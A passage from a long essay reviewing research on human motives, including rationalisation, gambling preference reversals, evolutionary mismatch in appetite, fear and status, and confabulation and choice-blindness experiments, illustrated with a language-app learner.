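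Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think rationalising mainly protects people's reputations. They cite evidence that people do it less when their actions are private, and choose justifications that others will accept. People then stick to these justifications because going against them would damage their credibility. Altay and Mercier add that other animals also have instincts and habits to learn from, so if Cushman were right, it would be strange that only humans rationalise. But in another commentary, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones describe research showing that capuchin monkeys come to like a treat less after rejecting it, and the monkeys presumably aren't protecting their reputations. This doesn't establish Cushman's view either. The Harmon-Joneses think such changes help an animal commit to a decision and act on it without hesitating, whether or not its new attitude is accurate.

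### Did the infant already have the belief?

Walter Veit, Daniel Dennett and colleagues question what is fictional in Cushman's useful fictions. Dennett had long argued that an animal or machine has beliefs if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. By this standard, an infant who reliably pulls back from drops already believes, in a thin sense, that they are dangerous. A person who rationalises puts such a belief into words, and can then defend it, draw conclusions from it and feel bound by it. Their account is wrong about the mechanism that produced their behaviour, but it describes a real pattern in that behaviour.

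Cushman replies to this commentary and two others together, which he interprets as expressing doubt that people reason at all. He says we can predict a thermostat by treating it as if it wanted the room warm, but it doesn't work out the likely results of different actions and choose the best. Experiments show that people often do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reasoning is only talk, but Veit and colleagues accept that beliefs put into words can improve what people do later. They disagree with Cushman mainly about whether such a belief is new or already existed before it was put into words.

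The dispute affects how we should describe hidden motives. Suppose the learner realises that they open the app more often when friends ask about the streak. Veit and colleagues could say that the learner already wanted praise, because the learner's behaviour showed the pattern. Cushman could say that praise had trained a habit, and that it became a goal only when the learner noticed this. Both could accept the same observations, and neither has to suppose that part of the learner was secretly planning to win praise.

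### When the method of asking changes the answer

So far we have assumed that a person's behaviour at least points in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that it may not. They asked people to choose between two bets, and later to say how much money each bet was worth to them. Here are the bets and bids of one male student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards:

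| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36, to win 1,600 points | 25 in 36, to lose 150 | +385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36, to win 400 points | 1 in 36, to lose 100 | +386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

All three times, he chose Bet B but put a higher price on Bet A. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. If he were willing to trade on these answers, someone could sell him Bet A for 500 points, let him swap it for Bet B, and buy Bet B back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 100 points poorer.

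The three experiments involved 261 male undergraduates. In the first, 127 of 173 students later put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Few chose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including with bets that lost money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding, suspecting that people would be more careful with real money at stake. But with real money, people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the bets were hypothetical.

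Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk. They usually don't adjust enough, so the size of the prize influences the price too much. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting one they already had.

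The student may still have had a real preference for Bet B and been bad at pricing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found that people overpriced the riskier bet in most reversals, which supports this reading. The bets were also almost equally good on average. If Bet B had paid 4,000 points, hardly anyone would have priced Bet A higher. The experiments make it plausible that people construct preferences when options are close or unfamiliar, but some preferences, such as a thirsty person's preference for water over sand, exist before anyone asks about them.

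The learner's options may be unfamiliar enough that the wording of a question affects what they consider. They think about the result when asked how much they would pay to speak Chinese, and about the effort when asked to choose between the app and a tutor tonight. This could explain why Duolingo's users said they would pay to practise conversation but didn't want to do it right then, though nobody has tested them in this way.

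### Improvising from precedent

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden beliefs or motives. Readers of *Anna Karenina* can argue about why Anna killed herself, but there is no fact to find beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks real people are similar. If Anna had been real and had survived, her answers to questions about her motives would have been further interpretations, not reports of something hidden in her mind.

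Chater compares this to an illusion in reading. People feel that they see a whole page of clear text. But experimenters can track a reader's eyes and replace every letter with an X except those in a small window around where the reader is looking. If the window moves with the eyes, readers don't notice. They think the whole page is there because each part appears when they look at it. Chater argues that motives seem to have been there all along for the same reason, since the mind invents an answer as soon as someone asks. He also draws on experiments in which people sincerely defend choices they never made.

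People are still fairly consistent. Chater's explanation is that they interpret each situation in light of how they have acted and thought before, much as judges follow earlier cases. The learner opens the app tonight because they opened it last night, and has come to think of themselves as someone learning Chinese. Looking for a deeper motive would be pointless. The explanations they give themselves still matter, because each one becomes a precedent for the next.

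Chater's view works better for ambitions than for cravings. A smoker on a long flight goes on wanting a cigarette however he explains the feeling to himself. Everything in the past of Emily, the chemistry student in Arpaly's example, suggested she would enjoy her doctorate, but she was miserable. Chater could reply that such feelings are real and that people improvise only their interpretations. But some interpretations fit better than others. Emily was mistaken when she called herself lazy, so there was some fact about her to be mistaken about, and her mind can't have been completely flat in Chater's sense.

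### A master that rewrites what people care about

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a post inspired by Robin Hanson's writings, Wei Dai models people as having hidden motives but still finds no obvious place to look for their real preferences. Dai imagines a simple agent with two parts. The master represents the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave represents the conscious mind and decides what the agent does. The master can't act for itself, but it can give the slave pleasure or pain and change what the slave cares about.

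For example, the master may make the slave obsessed with number theory, because a good mathematician gains status. The mathematician may then suddenly feel that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy instead, because the master has noticed a better route to status and power. The slave is unaware of this. The model also explains how someone can honestly seek power for altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once they have it.

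Pinsof argues that noble goals are mostly public relations. Dai's mathematician, by contrast, loves number theory and works on it for its own sake. One commenter doubted that a master seeking status and power would choose mathematics. They suggested instead that people evolved a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, and that this tendency sometimes misfires. That would explain strange hobbies without assuming a master that plans ahead.

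Dai wanted to test proposals for extracting a person's preferences and making them consistent, and asked whether such a method should extract the master's preferences or the slave's. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's values look like the real ones and the slave's like a means to them. But the slave is the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave's values also depend on when we ask, and Dai thinks the answer shouldn't be so arbitrary. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people love their partners for their own sake even though chance had a lot to do with whom they met. The remaining option is Hanson's compromise, though Dai doesn't see the reason for it.

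On this model, the learner sincerely wants to speak Chinese because doing so once seemed likely to impress people. If their friends start admiring marathon runners instead, the learner may find languages dull, take up running, and honestly say that they have grown out of Chinese.

The two years with the app are harder to explain with the model. A conscious slave that wanted to learn Chinese and controlled its own actions should have looked for a tutor. Dai says the model ignores weakness of will, but the slave also wants pleasure, so perhaps an enjoyable lesson each evening was enough to keep it from looking. Or the learner may not have checked whether the app worked, which is Salamon's explanation and doesn't require a master.

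## Do evolved motives still suit the world people live in?

A liking for praise helped ancestors who lived among a hundred or so people. People now follow the same motive in cities, with phones. The claim that evolution tuned our motives doesn't settle whether this one still helps them there, and the answer may differ for appetite, fear and ambition.

### Why aren't people like that already?

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), which is about drugs and genetic changes that might improve healthy people, offers one way to approach the question. It asks of each proposal why, if it would be such an improvement, people have not already evolved to be that way. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares asking this to following G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence until you know why it is there.

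Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer, one of which is that conditions have changed. Where a chocolate bar is always within reach, obesity and diabetes are greater dangers than hunger, so a weaker craving for sugar might now be an improvement, though it would once have been a risk.

People also value things other than reproductive success. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could easily have made the body produce a similar substance but didn't, so extra compassion presumably reduced our ancestors' reproductive success. They might have spared enemies who later came back, or helped people who never returned the favour. Someone could expect similar losses from the drug and still prefer a kinder life.

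The remaining answer is that evolution could not build the improvement, or has not had time to. The appendix easily becomes infected, which often killed people before there was surgery. But a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so shrinking it gradually would have raised the risk before lowering it. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a gene variant that raises reproductive success by 10 percent needs about 2,300 years to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. A variant that raises it by 0.1 percent needs 230,000 years.

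If none of these answers fits, they expect the supposed improvement to fail or to have a hidden drawback. If one does fit, that removes only one reason for doubt, as their own example of aspirin shows. Fast-clotting blood protected ancestors who were often wounded. Bostrom and Sandberg suggested that because wounds are now rarer, thinning the blood with a low daily dose of aspirin can be beneficial. John McNeil and colleagues (2018) later gave aspirin or a placebo to about 19,000 healthy older people. Aspirin caused more serious bleeding and did not give them more years free of disability. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking it to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The explanation about wounds is still plausible, and these findings are consistent with Bostrom and Sandberg's view, since they offer their question as an aid to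 clinical trials and not as a replacement for them.

### From drugs to motives

*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post from LessWrong, takes the same challenge to methods for thinking better. We can also take it to motives, by treating a plan to override a feeling as a proposed improvement. Before ignoring the feeling, a person would ask:

- What did acting on this feeling do for ancestors, and which signs set it off?
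- Do those signs still go with the same result, and would a mistake still cost about as much?
- Do I want that result?
- Do I know something, or have a tool, that the feeling takes no account of?

A person should probably trust a feeling over a plan if the signs that trigger the feeling still mean what they used to, the person wants the result, and they have no new information or tool. They should also be careful if they don't know what the feeling was for.

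Suppose the learner decides to sleep five hours a night and spend the time saved on Chinese. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep does more than save energy, and that we understand its other functions poorly. There is no reason to think that modern life has removed the need for them, so having plenty of food is not a good enough reason to sleep less. The learner should sleep longer, because sleep also helps people remember new words, and coffee hides tiredness without replacing sleep.

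The pull of the app is a worse guide. Praise from an app doesn't come with real goodwill, as praise from friends still may. The learner may or may not want to be admired. They also know the State Department's figure, which the pull doesn't reflect. They might still decide to carry on because the game is fun, but they have no reason to trust the pull over their own judgment.

We can often skip this test. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious because a mistake with someone's brain may be serious and hard to undo, but ignoring an urge for a week usually does no lasting harm. If a trial is easy and the result shows quickly, trying is better than guessing about our ancestors. The test is more useful for decisions that people can't easily repeat, such as whether to have children or move away from everyone they know.

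### A good alarm in a safer place

An alarm that evolved under a sound rule can become a burden when the environment changes. In the earlier example, fleeing used 200 calories and an attack meant losing 20,000, so the threshold for running was a 1 percent chance of a predator. Suppose one kind of rustle used to mean a predator 5 percent of the time, and animals evolved to run whenever they heard it. Their descendants live where farmers have shot nearly all the predators, and the same rustle now means a predator only 0.01 percent of the time.

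| For every 100 rustles | When 5 percent were predators | When 0.01 percent are predators |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of always fleeing | 20,000 calories | 20,000 calories |
| Average cost of always staying | 100,000 calories | 200 calories |
| Better policy | Flee, which saves 80,000 | Stay, which saves 19,800 |

The threshold is still 1 percent. The animal errs by reacting to the rustle as if the chance of a predator were still 5 percent, and it now burns two million calories for each attack it avoids. If attacks also became ten times less harmful, the threshold would rise to 200/2,000, or 10 percent, and running would not be worthwhile even at the old 5 percent chance.

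Human fears about infection may also be poorly suited to modern life. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe how people treat even obesity and old age as signs of disease, and explain this by the same alarm rule. They add that outsiders once carried germs to which locals had no resistance, so people may have evolved to be wary of strangers. In a city with vaccines and antibiotics, that wariness prevents little illness. It also hurts the people treated as threats, a harm that the alarm rule leaves out.

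Prejudice against foreigners may have little to do with avoiding germs. Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen (2018) found that people were less comfortable about contact with someone who looked ill, but that whether the person belonged to another ethnic group made no such difference.

Many alarms can also adjust with experience. An animal that stays put for a few rustles and comes to no harm may stop running from them, but one that always runs can't learn that they are harmless. Likewise, a man who is afraid of lifts and always takes the stairs has no chance to learn that lifts are safe. Therapists treat such fears by getting people to stay in the situation long enough to see that no harm comes. This is a problem for the deference claim in places that have become safer, because people who obey an outdated fear avoid the experience that would correct it.

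### What status still buys

Ambition looks better fitted, at least for men in some societies. *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. Depending on the study, status meant wealth, political influence, hunting skill or physical strength. The correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Status therefore accounted for less than 4 percent of the differences in reproductive success between men. In other primates the correlation was 0.80.

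Small advantages can matter a great deal over thousands of generations, and the advantage high-status men had was widespread. It did not differ significantly between foragers and farmers, or between measures of status. It came more from the number of children these men had than from how well those children fared.

However, the studies measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it. Men who fight for a high position and lose may leave fewer children than men who never try. Also, none of the 33 societies was industrial. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet (2008) looked at British people born in 1958 and found that men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. Women who earned more had fewer children. Nettle and Pollet also compared eight societies and found that the advantage to wealthy men was weakest in the industrial ones.

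Small families are the hardest case for anyone who thinks modern ambition still serves reproduction. Parents who have fewer children may be able to give each of them more, and the children's success may eventually lead to more descendants. Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that this would require the successful children or grandchildren to have larger families than other people at some point. If one couple has two children and another has four, and each of the four has two children, each of the two would need to have four for both couples to have eight grandchildren.

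Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) checked this with 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more. According to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, the benefits lasted up to four generations. But people who had small families had fewer descendants in total, and their children's success never led to enough extra births to make up the difference.

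Whether those parents' motives were badly fitted depends on what we are measuring. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) defines mismatch genetically, as what happens when variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. By that kind of standard, the Swedish parents are a good example. But if they wanted their children to do well, they may have succeeded. (They may also have been careful people who would have helped with homework however many children they had, so we can't credit family size with the whole benefit.) If a man's sweet tooth gives him diabetes at 60, after he has raised three children, it may not have reduced his reproductive success at all, but it has still ruined his health. Someone deciding whether to trust a motive will usually care more about that kind of harm than about how many descendants they will have.

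### The same appetite with different food

Researchers have tested appetite more directly than any other motive discussed here. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a US government hospital for four weeks. They served ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and meals made from ordinary ingredients for the other two, in random order. The meals served on both diets had the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much or as little as they liked.

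The participants ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kilograms. They rated the two kinds of food as equally pleasant, so taste alone does not explain the difference. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and may have eaten a lot before they began to feel full.

That trial was small and short, with twenty people over four weeks, but later trials mostly agree. Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight Japanese men a week on each diet, and the men ate about 800 more calories a day on the ultra-processed one. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) delivered food to 55 adults in England, who spent eight weeks on each diet at home. This time both diets followed official British healthy-eating guidelines. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the less processed diet and about 1 percent on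 the ultra-processed one. So ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight, and its ingredients and nutrients matter as well as how it is processed.

Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Brenda Davy and colleagues (2025) tested whether people eat more after a period on an ultra-processed diet. They gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 two weeks of each diet, in amounts that kept their weight steady, and then offered them a buffet. Overall, participants ate no more after the ultra-processed diet than after the other one, though those aged 18 to 21 did. Most adults may therefore overeat only while ultra-processed food is in front of them.

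These experiments don't test the ancestral hunger explanation. People might eat too much soft, calorie-dense food before feeling full whether their ancestors starved often or rarely. But the experiments do show that one person's appetite can work quite well with one kind of food and badly with another two weeks later. That makes the choice between trusting appetite and overruling it look too simple. People can do both by planning what to keep in the kitchen and then eating as much of it as they feel like.

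### More rivals than anyone evolved to have

Yong and colleagues extend the idea of mismatch from food to stress, but they separate mismatch from ordinary strain. We would expect people whose feelings are working normally to be anxious before a contest or miserable after losing one. Stress counts as a mismatch only if it involves some condition that our ancestors did not face.

Yong and colleagues propose that the scale of modern social life makes people feel that they face much fiercer competition, and that sometimes they do. Someone in a band of 100 to 150 people could be the best storyteller and know it, whereas a storyteller today can compare themselves with the most successful writers alive at any hour. Yong and colleagues think this competition, real or perceived, helps to explain status anxiety, reckless investing, withdrawal from work, low birth rates, aggression and depression.

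Their paper reviews earlier findings, including that psychological disorders become more common as societies industrialise and that violent crime is higher where incomes are more unequal. Both fit the hypothesis, but industrial societies also have more psychiatrists to diagnose people, and unequal places differ from equal ones in many other ways. *Mind the gap* presents a questionnaire on how mismatched people's lifestyles are and relates the scores to health and wellbeing. This link is also hard to interpret, because a depressed person may stop exercising and seeing friends, so a mismatched lifestyle can be the result of feeling bad as well as the cause.

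Yong and colleagues explain how to test their hypothesis. It predicts that crowds, inequality and displays of success make people feel more competitive, while a lack of greenery only makes them tired and stressed. They note that researchers have rarely studied these conditions together. The hypothesis also predicts that people who compare themselves with their neighbours mind inequality less than people who compare themselves with the whole country, and that the same set of enviable profiles bothers people more when viewed in one long session than in several short ones.

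Their predictions about how people will respond to the competition are weaker. They predict that people who think they can't win will drop out if they are free to, and try harder if they aren't. Those who try harder and fail will blame themselves if the contest seemed fair and attack others if it did not. These rules cover almost anything a person might do, so they make a real prediction only if researchers ask people beforehand how fair and winnable the contest seems. Otherwise, it is too easy to say after a man turns violent that he must have thought the contest unfair.

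The prediction about birth rates is more specific. If two couples have the same income and housing, the one that sees more polished images of other people's parenting should want fewer children. This may well be true, but such images can't explain the whole decline. Many of the Swedes in Goodman's study had small families, and most of them had finished having children before home computers existed.

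Competition for status is not new either. Yong and colleagues describe ancestral bands as highly egalitarian, but von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant evidence that status mattered less to men's reproduction among foragers than among farmers. If anything has changed, it may be the number of rivals more than the rewards of status.

### Shrewd about friends, lost in politics

Pinsof thinks people are shrewd about their own interests and look foolish only because they claim to pursue nobler ones. In his reply, *We Are Confused, Maladapted Apes Who Need Enlightenment*, Dan Williams argues that modern politics and society are beyond what evolved judgment can grasp.

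People in a small band could see who had hunted and who hadn't, but a tenant who wants cheaper housing can't see how a rent limit will affect building over the next ten years. The tenant might be as selfish as Pinsof supposes and still support a policy that leaves them worse off. If Williams is right, some of the world's problems really are misunderstandings, and explaining things to people could help. *Is the political animal politically ignorant?*, a review of research on political attitudes, gives a related reason to expect confusion. Our political instincts evolved for small groups, and modern mass politics often fails to trigger them.

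Pinsof could reply that the tenant has no reason to get it right, since one vote among millions changes nothing. Williams makes much the same point in *To communicate scientific research, we need to confront motivated ignorance*, which calls public ignorance "often a strategic response" to incentives that set knowledge against self-interest. People might make political mistakes through confusion or through sensible indifference, so those mistakes are weak evidence about whether Pinsof or Williams is right.

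Private mistakes are better evidence, because the person who makes them suffers the consequences. Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell asked Americans over 50 three simple questions about compound interest, inflation and the risk of putting all one's money into a single company. Only about a third got all three right. By that age most people have made large decisions about mortgages and pensions, so they had every reason to know. It is hard to see ignorance of compound interest as a clever way of getting status or resources, although Pinsof could say that people manage by asking a shrewd relative, and some do.

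Both men could be right about different things. A person can read a friend's mood and know which boast will be well received, yet have no idea what a pension will be worth. People get daily feedback on their social judgments, but someone who misjudges a pension may not find out for thirty years, when it is too late to fix the mistake.

### Recipes that nobody worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people solved many problems through neither instinct nor reasoning. His best example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains chemicals that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days preparing it. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

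A cook who only boiled manioc root would remove the bitter taste and avoid being sick that evening, but the remaining poison could still damage her family's health over several years. If she relied on her evolved dislike of bitterness, she would judge the food safe too soon. Reasoning might mislead her more, because an intelligent cook who experimented with skipping steps would save hours of work and see no harm. She does better to copy her mother. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and centuries later it still poisons people in some places.

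Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) showed in a laboratory that a method can improve without anyone understanding it. They asked people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person could see the last two settings the previous person had tried and how fast the wheel had gone with each. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but the last person in each chain understood why no better than the first.

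This makes the dispute over the deference claim look incomplete, since both the evolved feeling and the explicit plan are wrong in the case of manioc. Tradition isn't always a safe alternative. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for centuries because a girl with ordinary feet might not find a husband. Customs also take time to form, so people haven't inherited any for using something as new as a language app.

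People have been learning their neighbours' languages for thousands of years, mostly by living, trading or marrying among speakers who gave them little choice but to use the language. A learner could copy this approach without knowing why it works. Henrich also argues that people are inclined to admire and imitate those who are successful, which is part of how good methods spread. A concern for status could therefore help a learner if it led them to spend time with people who speak Chinese well, but it would help less if it led them to copy a banker from a magazine, whose success may have had nothing to do with Chinese.

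### How to tell whether a motive fits

To evaluate an alarm such as fear, researchers would need to count how often the feared thing happens and measure the harm done by being afraid. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman (2020) did the first. They asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder to write down their worries and check later which had come true. About 91 percent had not. As with rustles, so many false alarms may still be justified if missing a real danger would be much worse. A 9 percent chance of disaster is worth a phone call to the doctor, but not a month of lost sleep that does nothing to reduce the danger. To judge these people's worry, we would have to know what it made them do and whether that helped.

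Appetite can be tested more cleanly. Researchers could give half the participants ordinary food and half ultra-processed food, then tell half of each group to eat when hungry and the rest to follow a meal plan. If appetite did as well as the plan with ordinary food but much worse with ultra-processed food, it would be well suited only to the ordinary food. If it did worse with both, that would be some evidence against the claim that evolution tuned appetite to ancestral food, unless ordinary modern food is also very unlike what our ancestors ate.

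Even when a motive clearly doesn't suit the world a person lives in, evolution might not be the cause. In *Two Different Mismatches*, Hoogland and Ploeger (2022) distinguish evolutionary mismatch from a mismatch between the world a person grew up in and the one they live in as an adult. A woman who went hungry as a child may still fill her cupboards with tins when she can easily afford food. If her younger sister grew up in better times and doesn't stockpile, that suggests the woman's hoarding comes from her childhood. If people hoard food however they were raised, an evolved motive is more likely.

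Researchers could test whether admiration still brings the learner the benefits it used to. They could follow people with long streaks and see whether the friends who praise them also lend them money, introduce them to others or visit when they are ill, more than the friends of similar people without a streak do. If so, the old motive still works, even if the learner never learns much Chinese.

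## Do people know why they act?

If a friend asks why they open the app every evening, the learner will have an answer, perhaps that a little practice each day adds up. Several famous experiments suggest that people can give false explanations of their own actions without realising it, which psychologists call confabulation. Kurzban and Chater rely on such findings, and Cushman thinks the findings show that people work backwards from what they did to beliefs they can use.

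### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study that they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no, and most looked worried by the question. In a similar study with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favour the one on the right.

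In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a task that included naming a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 percent to 20. The students said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box, and almost never mentioned the word pairs unless someone asked about them. However, these figures imply that about half of the students who gave the expected answer after learning a related pair would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses it" may have been their true reason.

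Nisbett and Wilson also cite a less trivial case, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies, such as the sound of someone having a seizure in another room. The more witnesses there were, the less likely any one of them was to help, yet participants insisted that the other people had not influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they did something, they judge what would plausibly cause that kind of behaviour instead of introspecting. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just be saying why people generally enjoy parties. If so, an outsider should be able to explain a person's choices as well as the person can.

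To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers then said how much each fact had influenced them, while outsiders who had not seen the application guessed. The readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlations ranged from -0.31 to 0.14 for judgments of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible she was. The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports in both cases.

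This is stronger evidence than the stockings experiment, but it compares group averages, so a reader who correctly said that clumsiness bothers her more than it bothers most people would have looked mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their studies to estimate how often people are wrong in daily life.

### Were the shoppers wrong about themselves?

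David Shanks, whose team failed to reproduce the effects of romantic cues, also disputes the stockings study. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that position probably did not cause the shoppers' choices directly. People looked at the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each pair that seemed at least as good as the last, they would always end up choosing the pair on the far right, because the pairs were identical. A shopper who followed this rule would be correct to say that she was judging quality and that position played no part. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously influenced by the day.

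The shoppers looked from left to right, but nobody asked them whether they used such a rule, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It still means they misjudged the stockings, since the pair they chose was no better than the others, but people can misjudge stockings while knowing their own minds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse what caused a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a fair target for introspection.

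In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher adds that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Judging self-knowledge by this study would be like judging colour vision in the dark. In another commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Researchers have spent nearly fifty years reinterpreting the stockings study but seem to have made little effort to repeat it.

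### Defending a face one did not choose

Another weakness of the stockings study is that it can't show which shoppers were influenced by position, because 13 of the 52 would have chosen the pair on the right by chance alone. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which the group thought nobody else was carrying on.

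Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 percent. People were no more likely to notice when the two women looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness.

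Some participants justified the swapped photograph by mentioning something that only it showed. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might praise the other woman's dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling. Many answers were too vague to match to either photograph. On average, participants' explanations sounded as certain, detailed and emotional for swapped photographs as for ones they had chosen.

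True and made-up explanations can sound alike. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up the explanations of their real choices, but the resemblance doesn't show that they do. A mistaken witness may be as confident as an accurate one, and we don't conclude that the accurate witness saw nothing.

Several studies have replicated the basic finding. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore who did the task on a computer noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at once. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that 87 adolescents noticed about 10 percent of swaps at once, whether or not the choice had much to do with them, though more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

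The Lund group then tested opinions. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey on moral questions, using a trick page that reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When participants read their answers back, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers on policy so that the answers seemed to favour the other coalition. Voters detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. Afterwards, 48 percent were open to voting for the other coalition, though some of them had been undecided from the start.

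### Noticing without saying so

Participants may just have been polite, since telling a researcher "that isn't the one I chose" means accusing them of a mistake or a trick. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. A team in Tübingen has since tested this more carefully in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025).

In the team's main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They objected to 56 percent of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, showed participants all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants identified 84 percent of the swaps and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. The ten who had never objected did as well as the rest. Nine of these ten said they had thought the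 swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph on the screen anyway. If they knew they had not chosen that photograph, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

The memory test may exaggerate how much people noticed at the time. Someone who remembers explaining why they chose one photograph, and now sees that they prefer the other, could work out that the two were swapped. But participants' pupils also widened more at swapped photographs than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing about a swap, which suggests surprise. An earlier study found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort.

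The result was much weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, and afterwards they could identify only 29 percent of the swaps they had not objected to. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so the original experiment may have used the kind of picture in which a swap is hardest to notice. Participants in Tübingen also objected immediately to far more swaps than those in Lund or Singapore. Some choice blindness is probably real, but we can't assume that everyone who doesn't object failed to notice the swap.

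The size of the effect also depends on how much people care. The Tübingen team cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of swaps, and others in which people more often noticed changes to opinions they held strongly. In the team's own experiments, people who were more confident of a choice were more likely to object. Choice blindness is therefore strongest when people barely prefer one option to the other and the choice has no consequences. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, notes that most people who hear about the original experiment are confident that they would have noticed the swap. That confidence is probably justified for everyday choices such as lunch, but not for a choice between two strangers' faces.

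### A chicken, a shovel and a divided brain

The most dramatic confabulations come from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons have cut the fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and receives what they see to the right of where they are looking. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what they see to the left. Once the fibres are cut, researchers can show a picture to only one hemisphere.

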